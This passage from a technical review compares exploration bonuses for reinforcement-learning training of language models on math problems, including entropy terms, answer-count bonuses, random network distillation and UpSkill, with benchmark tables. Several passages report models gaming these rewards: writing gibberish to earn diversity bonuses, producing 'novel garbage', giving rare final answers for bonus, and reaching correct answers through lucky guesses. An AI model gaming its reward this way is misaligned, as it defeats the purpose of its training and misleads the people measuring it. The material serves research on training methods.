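Compared with updating on every token, this raised accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME by 7.7 and 11.0 percentage points on Qwen3-32B, and by 5.2 and 4.8 points on Qwen3-14B. The two methods performed about equally on Qwen3-8B. Training only on the other 80 percent of tokens made performance much worse, so most of the useful signal seems to come from the forks.

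### How the methods compare

Jiang and colleagues evaluated most of these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged the results over five math benchmarks. Majority voting takes the most common answer among 8 or 32 rollouts.

| Method | Accuracy of one rollout | Accuracy by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO alone | 44.2% | 48.7% |
| Entropy term in the objective | 44.5% | 49.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 43.0% | 48.2% |
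| KL-Cov | 44.5% | 49.5% |
| Entropy-based advantage | 43.5% | 46.4% |
| High-entropy tokens only | 43.3% | 49.8% |
| SIREN | 46.1% | 54.6% |

Only SIREN improved on Dr. GRPO by more than about a percentage point. The researchers who ran the comparison also developed SIREN, and about four-fifths of its gain in majority voting comes from seven additional problems on the two AIME sets. The comparison may also understate the other methods, since Clip-Cov, KL-Cov and the restriction to high-entropy tokens all gained most on larger models.

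### Why more randomness seldom produces a new solution

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens contains far more useless continuations than useful ones, and an entropy term doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose the model is nearly certain of a token and the term moves 1 percent of the probability elsewhere. Spreading that 1 percent evenly over the whole vocabulary, where most tokens are useless, raises entropy by about 0.171, which earns about three times the bonus of the 0.056 increase from giving it all to a single sensible alternative.

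Jiang and colleagues found that after their model's entropy exploded, its probabilities for the first token were nearly uniform, entropy was high at almost every position, and its output was mostly meaningless. They suggest that one odd token makes the next less certain, so the disorder builds up over a long solution.

Even a little randomness is harmful over thousands of tokens. If each token has a probability q of ruining the solution, the probability that none of T tokens ruins it is (1 − q)^T.

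| Chance of a ruinous token | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 99% | 96% | 85% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 67% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 1.8% | 0.00001% |

A ruinous token here means one from which the solution doesn't recover, since a model can sometimes notice a mistake and correct it. If each token in a 4,000-token solution has a 0.01 percent chance of being ruinous, the solutions without a ruinous token would have to succeed about one and a half times as often as before to keep p unchanged. At 0.1 percent, they would have to succeed about 55 times as often. This is why SIREN restricts its entropy term to likely tokens and a few positions.

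Text can also vary a great deal without any change in the method of solution. Yu and colleagues separate the two with an exact identity for sound, correct solutions to a problem:

total entropy = entropy of the strategies + average entropy within each strategy

The second term is usually far larger. A 1,000-token solution with an average entropy of 0.3 per token has a total entropy of about 300. The choice between two equally common strategies contributes only 0.69 of that, so a model could lose one of them while its measured entropy fell by only about 0.2 percent. Yang and colleagues make the same criticism of most exploration methods, saying that their outputs may differ on the surface but follow the same line of reasoning. Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, therefore reward differences between whole solutions.

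Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions by strategy and found that every trained model they could assess spread its solutions over effectively fewer strategies than its base model did. Models that kept more of this variety tended to have a higher pass@64, but the evidence is weak because there were only five or six models of each size. Yu and colleagues also found that token entropy was higher in failed rollouts than in successful ones on the same problems, so high average entropy may come partly from solutions that are already going wrong.

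### What is left in an all-wrong group

Most of these methods do nothing for an all-wrong group. Raising the clipping bound has no effect because the updates it limits are already zero. The group's tokens have a c close to 0, so Clip-Cov and KL-Cov normally don't select them. In the method of Cheng and colleagues, the cap |A|/κ is 0, so the entropy term vanishes, as a gated bonus would. Restricting the update to forking tokens doesn't help either, because their advantages are all 0. Other researchers, however, have designed entropy-based advantages specifically for all-wrong groups.

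An entropy term in the objective does keep its gradient. The model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities, and the gradient of entropy with respect to token v's score is

−p(v) × (log p(v) + H)

This is negative for tokens with a probability above exp(−H) and positive for those below it. In the four-token example with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the gradient is −0.133 for the common token and +0.044 for each rare one. If one of the rare tokens begins the only workable approach and the other two lead nowhere, all three still get the same gradient. The reward doesn't appear in the formula, so the term flattens the distribution without favoring any approach.

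An entropy bonus could still help if the model has settled on one wrong answer, since flattening the distribution may shift some probability to a correct approach. But it also flattens the steps that the model was getting right. In experiments on problems that models never solved, entropy bonuses and higher clipping bounds failed to produce progress. If the trainer discards all-wrong groups before the update, as Cui and colleagues did, the bonus is not applied to that problem's rollouts at all.

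These methods can do little once nearly every sampled solution fails, as one run by Yu and colleagues shows. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with Clip-Cov, and its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8 percent at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000. Its solutions had grown to the token limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer dropped from 95.2 to 1.0 percent. Around the time of the collapse, most updates had no differences in reward to learn from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. Accuracy stayed near zero for the rest of the run.

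## Bonuses for final answers the model has rarely given

An entropy bonus rewards unusual wording as readily as a new approach. Song and colleagues avoid this by comparing solutions only by their final answers. Two solutions that end in 36 count as the same even if their wording differs, while one that ends in 48 counts as different. Their bonuses are additive, so they can still produce a gradient when every rollout in a group is wrong.

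### Lost variety spreads to unsolved problems

Song and colleagues first measured how ordinary GRPO affects the variety of answers to its training problems. A run that draws 8 rollouts per problem on each pass through the data has drawn 400 per problem after 50 passes. They compared such runs with the same number of samples from the base model, counting the problems each solved at least once and the different final answers each gave. A checking program treated mathematically equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, as one.

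GRPO solved training problems faster at first, but with enough samples the base model solved more of them. GRPO also produced fewer different answers, even on problems it had not yet solved.

All-wrong groups add nothing to the reward part of the update, so the loss of variety on unsolved problems must come from updates on other problems. Song and colleagues call this the transfer of diversity degradation. As the model settles on one answer to each problem it can solve, it also gives fewer different answers to problems it can't solve.

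The averages for unsolved problems aren't perfectly comparable, since GRPO and the base model fail on somewhat different problems. The count of solved problems doesn't have this flaw, and other work has found a similar spillover. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that training concentrates on problems the model already solves often, and that learning these can make it worse at others, which it calls negative interference. The paper's remedy is to train only on problems with low success rates. Liu's theorem about strategies that many problems share offers one possible mechanism for the interference.

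Song and colleagues also found that, even with a large number of samples, the base model gave fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average. That is few enough for a trainer to list the answers to each problem and count how often the model has given each one.

### The four bonuses

Each method adds a bonus to the GRPO advantage:

weight of rollout i = A_i + c × bonus_i

The coefficient c is 0.1 for Llama models and 0.2 for Qwen models. Plain UCB adapts the bandit bonus, with N as the number of times the model has given this answer to this problem:

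UCB bonus = min(1, 1/√N)

UCB-Mean and UCB-Con subtract a baseline, so the bonus can be negative:

UCB-Mean bonus = UCB bonus − average UCB bonus of the other rollouts in the group

UCB-Con bonus = UCB bonus − b₀

Here b₀ is a constant, set to 1 for the easier training problems and 0.5 for the harder ones. The Batch method ignores history and penalizes repetition within the group:

Batch bonus = −(number of other rollouts in the group with the same answer) / G

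Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 72 and a group of four rollouts ends in 36, 36, 48 and 7. Across all of training, the model has given the answer 36 twenty-five times, 48 four times and 7 once.

| Final answer | Times seen | UCB | UCB-Mean | UCB-Con, b₀ = 0.5 | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 25 | 0.2 | −0.37 | −0.3 | −0.25 |
| 36 | 25 | 0.2 | −0.37 | −0.3 | −0.25 |
| 48 | 4 | 0.5 | +0.03 | 0 | 0 |
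| 7 | 1 | 1 | +0.70 | +0.5 | 0 |

GRPO alone would give all four rollouts a weight of 0. UCB-Con with c = 0.2 gives them −0.06, −0.06, 0 and +0.10, so the update makes the reasoning that led to 7 more likely and the reasoning that led to 36 less likely. The calculation does not use the correct answer, 72, so if the model arrived at 7 by misreading the problem, training reinforces the misreading.

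But the UCB-Con bonus for 7 falls to +0.21 once the model has given that answer twice, reaches 0 at four times, and is negative after that. UCB-Con therefore works largely by elimination, favoring an answer the first few times it appears and then pushing the model away from it. With b₀ = 1, the bonus is never positive, so UCB-Con works only by elimination.

Elimination suits this task better than the original bandit bonus. A bandit learner must try each option repeatedly because rewards are noisy. A verifier always scores the same answer the same way, so one failure is enough to rule an answer out, as Song and colleagues point out. Plain UCB still gives a bonus of 0.2 to an answer that has failed 25 times. Song and colleagues suspect that returning to known wrong answers makes the model worse on new problems. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) proves a related result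 for a small constructed environment with four possible observations. Over 64 or more steps, every policy that maximizes the total 1/√N bonus skips an initial inspection step, so seeking rare observations isn't the same as gathering information.

Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average gradient, though. Raising the weight of every possible rollout by the same amount has no net effect, because the probabilities must still sum to 1. Plain UCB pushes up all four rollouts in the example, but over many groups, answers with below-average bonuses still lose probability. UCB-Con's advantage must come from how it behaves in small random groups, or from a special rule for all-correct groups.

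UCB-Mean can give a positive bonus to an answer that has already failed many times, which the constant in UCB-Con prevents. In a group whose answers have counts of 400, 400, 400 and 100, the UCB bonuses are 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1. UCB-Mean gives the last answer +0.05 despite its 100 failures, while UCB-Con gives it −0.4.

The methods also differ when a model is stuck on one wrong answer. If all 8 rollouts give the same answer, UCB-Mean assigns 0 to each, so there is again no gradient. Batch assigns −0.875 to each, and UCB-Con assigns a negative value once the answer is familiar. If all 8 rollouts give different wrong answers, Batch penalizes none of them and produces no gradient.

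In groups with both correct and wrong rollouts, correctness outweighs all of these bonuses. A wrong rollout in a mixed group of 8 has an advantage of −0.38 or lower, and the largest bonus is 0.2 after multiplying by c, so the rollout's total weight stays negative. The bonuses can give a wrong answer a positive weight only when the whole group is wrong.

### Masking the answer and sparing correct groups

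A model could collect these bonuses without exploring, by writing its usual reasoning and then giving an unusual final answer. Song and colleagues therefore mask the final answer in the update, so the gradient comes only from the reasoning tokens. Training can then reinforce reasoning that tends to lead to a rare answer, but it can't directly teach the model to print one. The mask doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is good, since a careless mistake can also lead to a rare answer.

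UCB-Mean and UCB-Con set the bonus to 0 for every rollout in an all-correct group. The GRPO advantages in such a group are all 0, so a nonzero bonus would determine the update by itself, as it does in an all-wrong group. For example, if the model had already given the correct answer 100 times, UCB-Con with b₀ = 0.5 would assign −0.4 to each rollout and make the model less likely to give that answer.

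This conflict arises because most mathematics problems have only one correct answer. For questions with many correct answers, *SPADER* (2026) uses a similar rarity reward of 1/N, where N is the number of times an item appears across the group. There, a rare item may be a correct one that the other rollouts missed.

### Historical and batch exploration

The UCB methods use historical exploration, and Batch uses batch exploration. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. It could earn a high historical bonus by giving the same little-used answer in all 8 rollouts and switching to another answer on the next pass. It would then cover many answers during training but give only one on each pass. Under Batch, a model could give the same set of eight different wrong answers on every pass without penalty.

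Song and colleagues find neither extreme in practice. They see the two kinds as complementary, because wider coverage during training leaves more answers for each group to draw on, and variety within groups makes early collapse less likely.

Historical exploration also depends on returning to the same problems many times. Their 700-step runs, with 256 problems per step, made about 24 passes through the easy problem set and 47 through the medium one. A run like Kim and colleagues', which made about 1.5 passes through its problems, would have almost no history of answers to count.

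### Results in training and on new problems

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base with groups of 8. The easy set contains MATH's 7,500 training problems, and the medium set contains 3,840 problems from the dataset released with *DAPO*. They ran each combination with three random seeds and averaged test scores over MATH500, the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and AMC23, another set of competition problems.

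Plain UCB consistently solved more training problems than GRPO, with larger gains on the harder set, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to the test problems. At each method's best checkpoint, plain UCB had a lower pass@1 than GRPO in three of the four combinations of model and training set. Subtracting a baseline slightly reduced the number of training problems solved but improved test scores.

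UCB-Con had the highest peak pass@1 in all four combinations, ahead of GRPO by 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points. Its peak pass@32 was also higher than GRPO's in three combinations, but on the medium set with Llama it reached 44.8 percent and GRPO reached 47.4. By the end of training, Batch usually did better at large k. The table gives the final pass@1 and pass@32, in percent.

| Method | Llama, easy | Llama, medium | Qwen, easy | Qwen, medium |
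|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.5 / 39.5 | 19.6 / 36.2 | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.9 / 58.0 |
| UCB | 23.3 / 42.5 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.2 / 58.0 |
| UCB-Mean | 23.3 / 41.4 | 22.1 / 37.2 | 38.7 / 58.6 | 40.7 / 60.3 |
| UCB-Con | 22.8 / 41.7 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 41.9 / 58.9 |
| Batch | 23.8 / 42.6 | 22.7 / 41.0 | 38.2 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

Batch's final pass@32 was 1.4 to 4.8 points higher than GRPO's. Some of the smaller differences could be noise, since GRPO's results had a standard deviation of up to 3.4 points across seeds.

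Training for too long lowered pass@32 by more than any of the bonuses raised it. GRPO's pass@32 for Llama on the medium set fell from 47.4 percent at its best checkpoint to 36.2 percent at the end. In all four combinations, GRPO's best pass@32 was higher than the final pass@32 of every exploration method. Picking the best of many checkpoints afterward inflates the peak figures somewhat, but stopping earlier looks like a serious alternative to adding a bonus.

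Batch increased the number of different answers within groups of 8 only on unsolved problems, where it averaged 5.39, compared with 4.81 for GRPO and 4.86 for UCB-Con. On solved problems, all three averaged about 2.3. These figures come from only two seeds, but the standard deviations were about 0.1 or less. UCB-Con barely differed from GRPO, as one would expect of a method that spreads its variety over the whole of training. Even GRPO gave nearly five different answers in 8 attempts at the unsolved problems, so a shortage of different answers may not have been what kept the model from solving them.

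### Where to add the bonus

All four bonuses are added after GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, recommend adding a rarity bonus before the division instead. They studied training without known answers, which rewards the most common answer in each group. Such training tends to collapse onto the majority answer, whether or not it is right.

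The bonus for an answer is −log(share of the group that gave it). When 7 of 8 rollouts agree, the dissenting rollout gets a bonus of log 8, or 2.08, and each of the others gets 0.13. The difference is log 7, or 1.95. The majority reward gives each of the 7 agreeing rollouts 1 more than the dissenting one, so the bonus outweighs it only if the bonus's coefficient c is above 0.51. If the trainer adds the bonus after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the division has already magnified the majority's lead about threefold, and c must exceed 1.55.

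Hwang and Hwang tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with c = 0.6. Without a bonus, between 66 and 79 percent of the problems they tracked ended with at least 95 percent of samples giving the same answer. Adding the bonus before the division reduced this to between 0 and 2 percent, while adding it afterward left it at 62 to 77 percent. Compared with using no bonus, adding it before the division raised pass@32 from 56.1 to 71.0 percent but lowered pass@1 from 48.1 to 36.5 percent.

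With a verifier, however, a bonus added before the division by the standard deviation dominates the update in an all-wrong group. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language models to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation, with a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on that reward, the models ended up succeeding at no more than 1 percent of tasks. Removing only the division brought performance back to the level of training without the extra reward. The extra reward was for accurate prediction rather than rare answers, but the division would magnify either. Song and colleagues add their bonuses after the division, which keeps the weights in an all-wrong group small.

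### What a count of wrong answers can achieve

Hwang and Hwang also proved that, in an idealized model of a single problem, a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes their order of probability. It can shrink the lead of the most likely answer, but no other answer can overtake it. Batch is a bonus of this kind on an unsolved problem until a success earns a reward. The proof doesn't cover historical counts, because an answer that has failed many times earns a lower UCB bonus than a new answer that is equally likely. The new answer can then become the more likely of the two.

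Spreading answers out can still make a first success more likely. If the correct answer were one of 50 that the model gives, and a bonus made all 50 equally common, p would be 2 percent, and about 15 percent of groups of 8 would contain a success. This is a best case. The correct answer may not be among the 50, and even if it is, the model may reach it by guessing.

Some later methods are more selective about which rare answers to reward. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also designed for training without known answers, multiplies rarity by certainty:

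bonus = (1 − share of rollouts with this answer) × (1 − uncertainty)

For an answer that appears once in 8 rollouts, an uncertainty of 0.2 gives a bonus of 0.70 and an uncertainty of 0.9 gives 0.09. This filters out some noise, but a confident mistake still receives nearly the full bonus.

Other papers reject bonuses for wrong rollouts. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that only variety among correct solutions matters, and adds its diversity term only to those solutions. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) compared allowing and withholding the bonus for wrong rollouts, using a measure of how much the texts differ. When wrong rollouts could earn the bonus, the model wrote ever longer responses and its test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor.

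This result doesn't transfer directly to counting answers, because writing more text doesn't make a final answer rarer, but it agrees with the mixed test results of plain UCB. The size of the bonus is also hard to set in additive methods. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a coefficient that is too small may produce no diversity, while one that is too large makes low-reward behavior optimal.

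### Tasks whose answers can't be counted

Counting works when a task has a fairly small number of short answers that a program can compare. A proof has no final number to count, and two valid proofs of a theorem establish the same result. Long programs nearly always differ as text, and counting their test results instead gives only two outcomes, pass or fail. Song and colleagues therefore limit their claims to verifiable tasks with a small answer space. For tasks without checkable answers, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) calculates novelty from the model's internal representation of each response.

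Counting final answers also misses variety in methods. A geometric and an algebraic solution that both end in 72 count as the same, so the bonus does nothing to preserve the less common method. Comparing the solutions' text doesn't reliably detect this variety either. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that standard diversity measures can rate two rewordings of one approach as more different than two solutions that use different approaches.

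Song and colleagues tested only single-turn problems and expected exploration to matter more in tasks with several turns. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* reports a discouraging early result from such a task. A model that searched documents gained less new ability when trained with a bonus for unusual sets of passages than with the task reward alone. The base model already made 40 to 45 different sequences of queries per problem, which left little room for improvement. The comparison is weak because a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000.

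### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses and mistakes that cancel out. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) gives an example in which a reader is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. The model correctly calculates that 120 pages remain. It then calculates the reading speed as 60 − 90 = −30 pages an hour, drops the minus sign without comment, and divides 120 by 30 to get the correct answer of 4 hours. In a multiple-choice question about rounding, the model writes that 65.141 rounds to "65.1 or 65.15" but still picks the right option.

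*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorted such cases from a 4-billion-parameter model into six types. In one type, called Miracle Steps, the model reaches a crucial step or the final answer through reasoning that human annotators could not follow or connect to the result.

A bonus for rare answers could make this worse. It encourages the model to try different answers on the problems it doesn't know how to solve, and a correct guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation. Since the update masks the final answer, it reinforces the flawed reasoning that preceded a lucky guess. This could partly explain why plain UCB solved more training problems without doing reliably better on new ones, though Song and colleagues did not check the reasoning in their solutions.

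Guessing also inflates pass@k. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Pass@k* that at large k, scores on problems with numerical answers partly measure how many chances the model gets. A model that guesses evenly among 50 plausible answers, one of them correct, has a pass@1 of 2 percent but a pass@32 of 48 percent. The paper's alternative, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the rollouts are correct. With τ = 0.1, problems that the model solves 2 percent of the time would not count. This would also exclude hard problems that the model rarely solves but solves by sound reasoning, so Cover@τ can't replace pass@k for detecting the first signs of a new ability.

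Yue and colleagues found sound derivations on GSM8K, which suggests that guesswork plays a limited role, although their base model had received no bonus for unusual answers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding final answers also encourages correct reasoning. This is plausible when the model solves a problem fairly often, because sound methods succeed more reliably than flawed ones and so receive more reinforcement over many groups. A first success on an unsolved problem is not averaged over many groups in this way. If it comes from a lucky guess, the next update strengthens the reasoning around that guess, and the group may contain no sound solution that would also be reinforced.

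## Bonuses for unfamiliar reasoning

Because counting final answers misses differences in method, other bonuses depend on the whole solution and reward unfamiliar reasoning. Long solutions are almost never identical, so each of these bonuses requires a measure of their similarity. Most use a neural network for this, often the language model itself. The model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at every token of a text, and similar texts tend to have similar hidden states.

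### Counting solutions that never repeat

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried a count-based bonus. They summarized each solution as one hidden state, multiplied it by a random matrix and kept only the signs of the results. Ten signs, for example, would sort solutions into 1,024 cells. The bonus was proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of solutions in the cell so far. Most solutions landed in the same cell or in neighboring ones, so the counts barely distinguished different lines of reasoning.

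Counting exact hidden states has the opposite problem, because nearly every one is unique, as *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. A coin-flipping network estimates a count without using cells. Each time a solution appears, the trainer draws d random values, each +1 or −1, and trains a small network to predict them from the hidden state. Nothing can predict a coin flip, so the network's best output is the average of the flips drawn for that state so far. After one visit the average is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After n visits, the expected square is 1/n. The bonus is therefore

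bonus = √(average of the d squared outputs) ≈ 1/√n

For a state seen nine times, this is about 0.33. Using many coins makes the estimate less noisy.

*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) applied this to training a model on people's preferences between responses, and *Count Counts* applied it to reasoning. The network gives similar outputs for similar hidden states, so a new solution can seem familiar if it resembles earlier ones. This is useful when the solutions share a method, but it makes a new method written in familiar language hard to detect.

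### Predicting a random network

Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues used on Montezuma's Revenge, also works on text. *Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a version called IMAGINE (earlier i-MENTOR). The fixed network and the predictor both take the problem and the solution as input, and the predictor's squared error e measures how unfamiliar the solution is.

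Scoring the text after every token worked badly. Five rollouts of 253 to 701 tokens contain 2,434 partial solutions, and all five contribute short ones while only the longest contribute long ones. The predictor therefore saw far too few long texts. IMAGINE scores each complete rollout once instead, and gives the bonus only to wrong ones:

bonus = 0.5 × (e − lowest e in the batch) / (highest e − lowest e) × 40 / (40 + n)

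The last factor shrinks as n grows during training. The trainer adds the bonus after GRPO computes the advantage. In a group of 5 with one success, each wrong rollout has an advantage of −0.5, so the bonus can cancel the whole penalty for the least familiar one early in training.

With Qwen2.5-3B and GRPO, the bonus raised accuracy from 38.7 to 47.4 percent on Countdown-4, a puzzle where the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. The gains were smaller on easier tasks, from 67.1 to 71.3 percent on a version with three or four numbers and from 80.8 to 82.5 percent on GSM8K. Switching to the DAPO training recipe without the bonus gave most of the same improvement on Countdown-4, reaching 46.9 percent. Adding the bonus to DAPO raised accuracy to 49.2 percent.

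On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 36.7 percent, or two more problems out of 30. For both models, average accuracy over 8 attempts exactly equaled pass@8. This can only happen if the 8 attempts at each problem were all right or all wrong, so the bonus hadn't given the finished model a useful variety of attempts. Gao and colleagues report more varied solutions during training, but they measured variety by the same prediction error that the bonus rewards.

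*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes two general weaknesses of the method. The method depends on suitable initial random weights, and its bonus fades as the predictor becomes accurate even on inputs it wasn't trained on.

### Surprise and disagreement

Dai and colleagues abandoned counting and used the model's own probabilities. For a solution of T tokens,

surprise = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token)

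total reward = r + ω × min(|r| / 3, surprise)

Here r is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and ω is a weight that falls during training. The surprise is the logarithm of the solution's perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A solution whose tokens all have a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and one whose tokens all have a probability of 0.8 has a surprise of 0.22. With ω = 1, their rewards are 1.11 and 1.22 if both are correct. If both are wrong, the rewards are −0.89 and −0.78, so confident mistakes get the largest penalty.

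The cap keeps a wrong solution's reward below zero, however surprising its text. Without the cap and the division by length, rewarding surprise would on average have the same gradient as an entropy bonus on whole solutions.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, the bonus raised average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2 to 50.6 percent. Pass@16 on the 2024 AIME rose from 41.9 to 48.5 percent, or about two problems. These gains depended on reducing the bonus's weight, ω, during training. With a constant ω, average accuracy was 48.2 percent, the same as with no bonus, and pass@16 was lower than GRPO's on all three benchmarks for which it was measured. The best schedule kept ω high at first and then cut it abruptly to zero.

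The second bonus in *CDE* uses PPO's reward-predicting network. Dai and colleagues gave that network several output heads and used the standard deviation of the heads' predictions as the bonus, capped at a third of the size of the advantage. Heads trained on different random subsets of the data should agree where data is plentiful. Disagreement did fall during training, and it was larger on problems from other datasets than on the training problems.

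Average accuracy was 46.5 percent with ordinary PPO, 46.6 with two heads, 48.5 with four and 48.6 with sixteen. Results varied widely across benchmarks. With four heads, pass@16 rose from 33.7 to 45.5 percent on the 2025 AIME but fell from 36.0 to 35.5 percent on the 2024 AIME.

Dai and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified linear setting, the disagreement among heads approaches a standard count-based bonus. The proof relies on training the heads on different data, but the four-head version trained every head on all the data and performed just as well, so its gain needs another explanation.

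### Distance between hidden states

Hidden states can also provide a bonus through geometry. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues developed one such bonus in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, and Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, adapted it. They average the final-layer hidden states over a solution's tokens and scale the result to length 1, giving a vector φ. The bonus is

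bonus = √(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ), where Σ = I + the sum of φᵢφᵢᵀ over earlier correct solutions

Here, I is the identity matrix, and Σ records the directions of earlier vectors. If all n earlier solutions had the vector φ, the bonus is 1/√(1 + n), which is 0.2 when n = 24. A vector at right angles to all earlier ones gets the full bonus of 1. The formula therefore extends counting to solutions that are only partly alike. Dai and colleagues had rejected this kind of bonus because inverting Σ takes a lot of computation when hidden states are large.

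Punjwani and Goldblum also tried a simpler measure, the average distance from a solution to its 16 nearest neighbors among the 4,096 most recent correct ones. Both measures worked slightly less well than random network distillation when they replaced it in the training method.

### Numbered strategies

Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, reward differences that the user can call up on demand. Each prompt begins with a strategy number z from 1 to 5, and the model earns a bonus for text that is much likelier under that number than under the others:

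bonus = Σ log [ p(token given strategy z) / average of p(token) over all five strategies ]

If a token has a probability of 0.5 under strategy 3 and 0.1 under each of the others, the average is 0.18 and the token contributes log(0.5/0.18), or 1.02. A token equally likely under all five contributes nothing. The average bonus estimates the mutual information between the strategy number and the solution, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Maximizing it should make the five strategies differ from each other and make each one consistent.

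Shah and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 GSM8K problems and tested them on 500 others, with one attempt per strategy. The table gives pass@1 and pass@5, in percent.

| Model | Before training | Correctness reward only | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 53.4 / 86.0 | 58.5 / 89.8 | 64.7 / 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 77.0 / 90.4 | 84.2 / 93.2 | 78.0 / 94.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 31.2 / 70.4 | 36.2 / 75.6 | 20.4 / 60.6 |

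These results come from the best of several settings, after the researchers excluded runs that collapsed. In some of those runs, the model earned the bonus by writing a different kind of gibberish for each strategy. One Llama run ended with 1 percent accuracy on its training problems, and two runs of the smallest model ended at zero.

Even in successful runs, the strategies often differed mainly in style. One Qwen model answered in Spanish under one strategy, in Chinese under another and in programming syntax under a third. A Llama model had two strategies that gave clean step-by-step solutions and a chaotic one that succeeded much less often than the others.

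This weakens the theoretical argument for the method. Shah and colleagues prove that more mutual information guarantees a higher pass@k, but they assume that strategies with different text also have different chances of success. Translating a solution into Spanish changes nearly every token but may not change its chance of success.

Results on a small arithmetic puzzle are another reason for caution. The bonus raised pass@5 from 79 to 90 percent but cut pass@1 from 79 to 39 percent. Ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty and no bonus did better on both measures, with a pass@5 of 93 to 94 percent and a pass@1 above 90 percent.

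### Variation that carries no information

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* examines why rewarding novelty can fail to lead an agent to useful information. In its example, a machine has an alarm that will ring once or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display, or keep the display, which shows random digits and colors that reveal nothing about the alarm. Inspecting is the better way to explore because the agent can still watch the alarm and could generate the random digits itself.

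Over a long enough period, the count bonus leads the agent to skip inspection. A reward for hard-to-predict observations favors the display too. So does a reward for empowerment, the agent's influence over what it will observe, because the buttons change the digits. The paper also analyzes *Diversity Is All You Need*, an earlier method that, like UpSkill, rewards distinguishable skills. In a different small environment, every set of skills that is optimal under this method's objective discovers a hidden fact at most half the time, although one action would always reveal it.

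Rewarding a reduction in uncertainty works better. If there are finitely many possibilities for how the environment works, and the agent initially gives each one some probability, then a policy that maximizes the total reduction in uncertainty is never strictly worse at gathering evidence than any other available policy. But if the agent is instead rewarded for the absolute size of each change in its beliefs, it can prefer learning three facts one at a time to learning four at once.

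The theorems are about perfectly optimized policies in tiny environments, so they don't predict how a trained language model will behave. But the same gap exists in reasoning. The model needs to find out which approach leads to a correct answer, and it can always write another unfamiliar passage that doesn't help it do so. None of the bonuses for unfamiliar reasoning measures progress toward finding out. Counting wrong final answers comes closer, because it rules answers out.

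### Damage to abilities the reward doesn't check

Punjwani and Goldblum found that giving a novelty bonus to every rollout made training unstable, because a model could increase its reward by "generating novel garbage". They therefore restricted the bonus to correct rollouts. Even then, adding it directly to DAPO's reward made the model's wording and answers more varied but its accuracy in mathematics slightly lower than with DAPO alone. On tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction following, the trained model scored lower than the base model.

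They attribute the drops to the reward covering only a small part of what the model can do. A model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn full reward on mathematics problems, so training would not detect or repair the loss. They measured modest drops, and only speculate that longer runs would do more damage.

UpSkill's results on code partly fit this explanation. Training on GSM8K with the bonus lowered the Llama model's pass@1 on a set of programming problems from 57.3 to 50.6 percent. Llama models trained without the bonus scored 53.9 and 58.0 percent. The Qwen models, however, improved slightly on the same problems.

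### A separate model for exploring

To avoid this damage, Punjwani and Goldblum train one model to explore and another to keep, in a method they call Exploration-Distillation. Both start from the same base model. The explorer trains with DAPO on the reward

reward = correctness + λ × novelty × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + length penalty

Correctness is scored +1 or −1, and the length penalty falls from 0 to −1 as a solution nears the token limit. A correct solution therefore earns at least 0 and a wrong one at most −1, so no value of λ can make a wrong solution outscore a correct one. Novelty is the prediction error of random network distillation, computed from hidden states at a quarter, half and three quarters of the model's depth.

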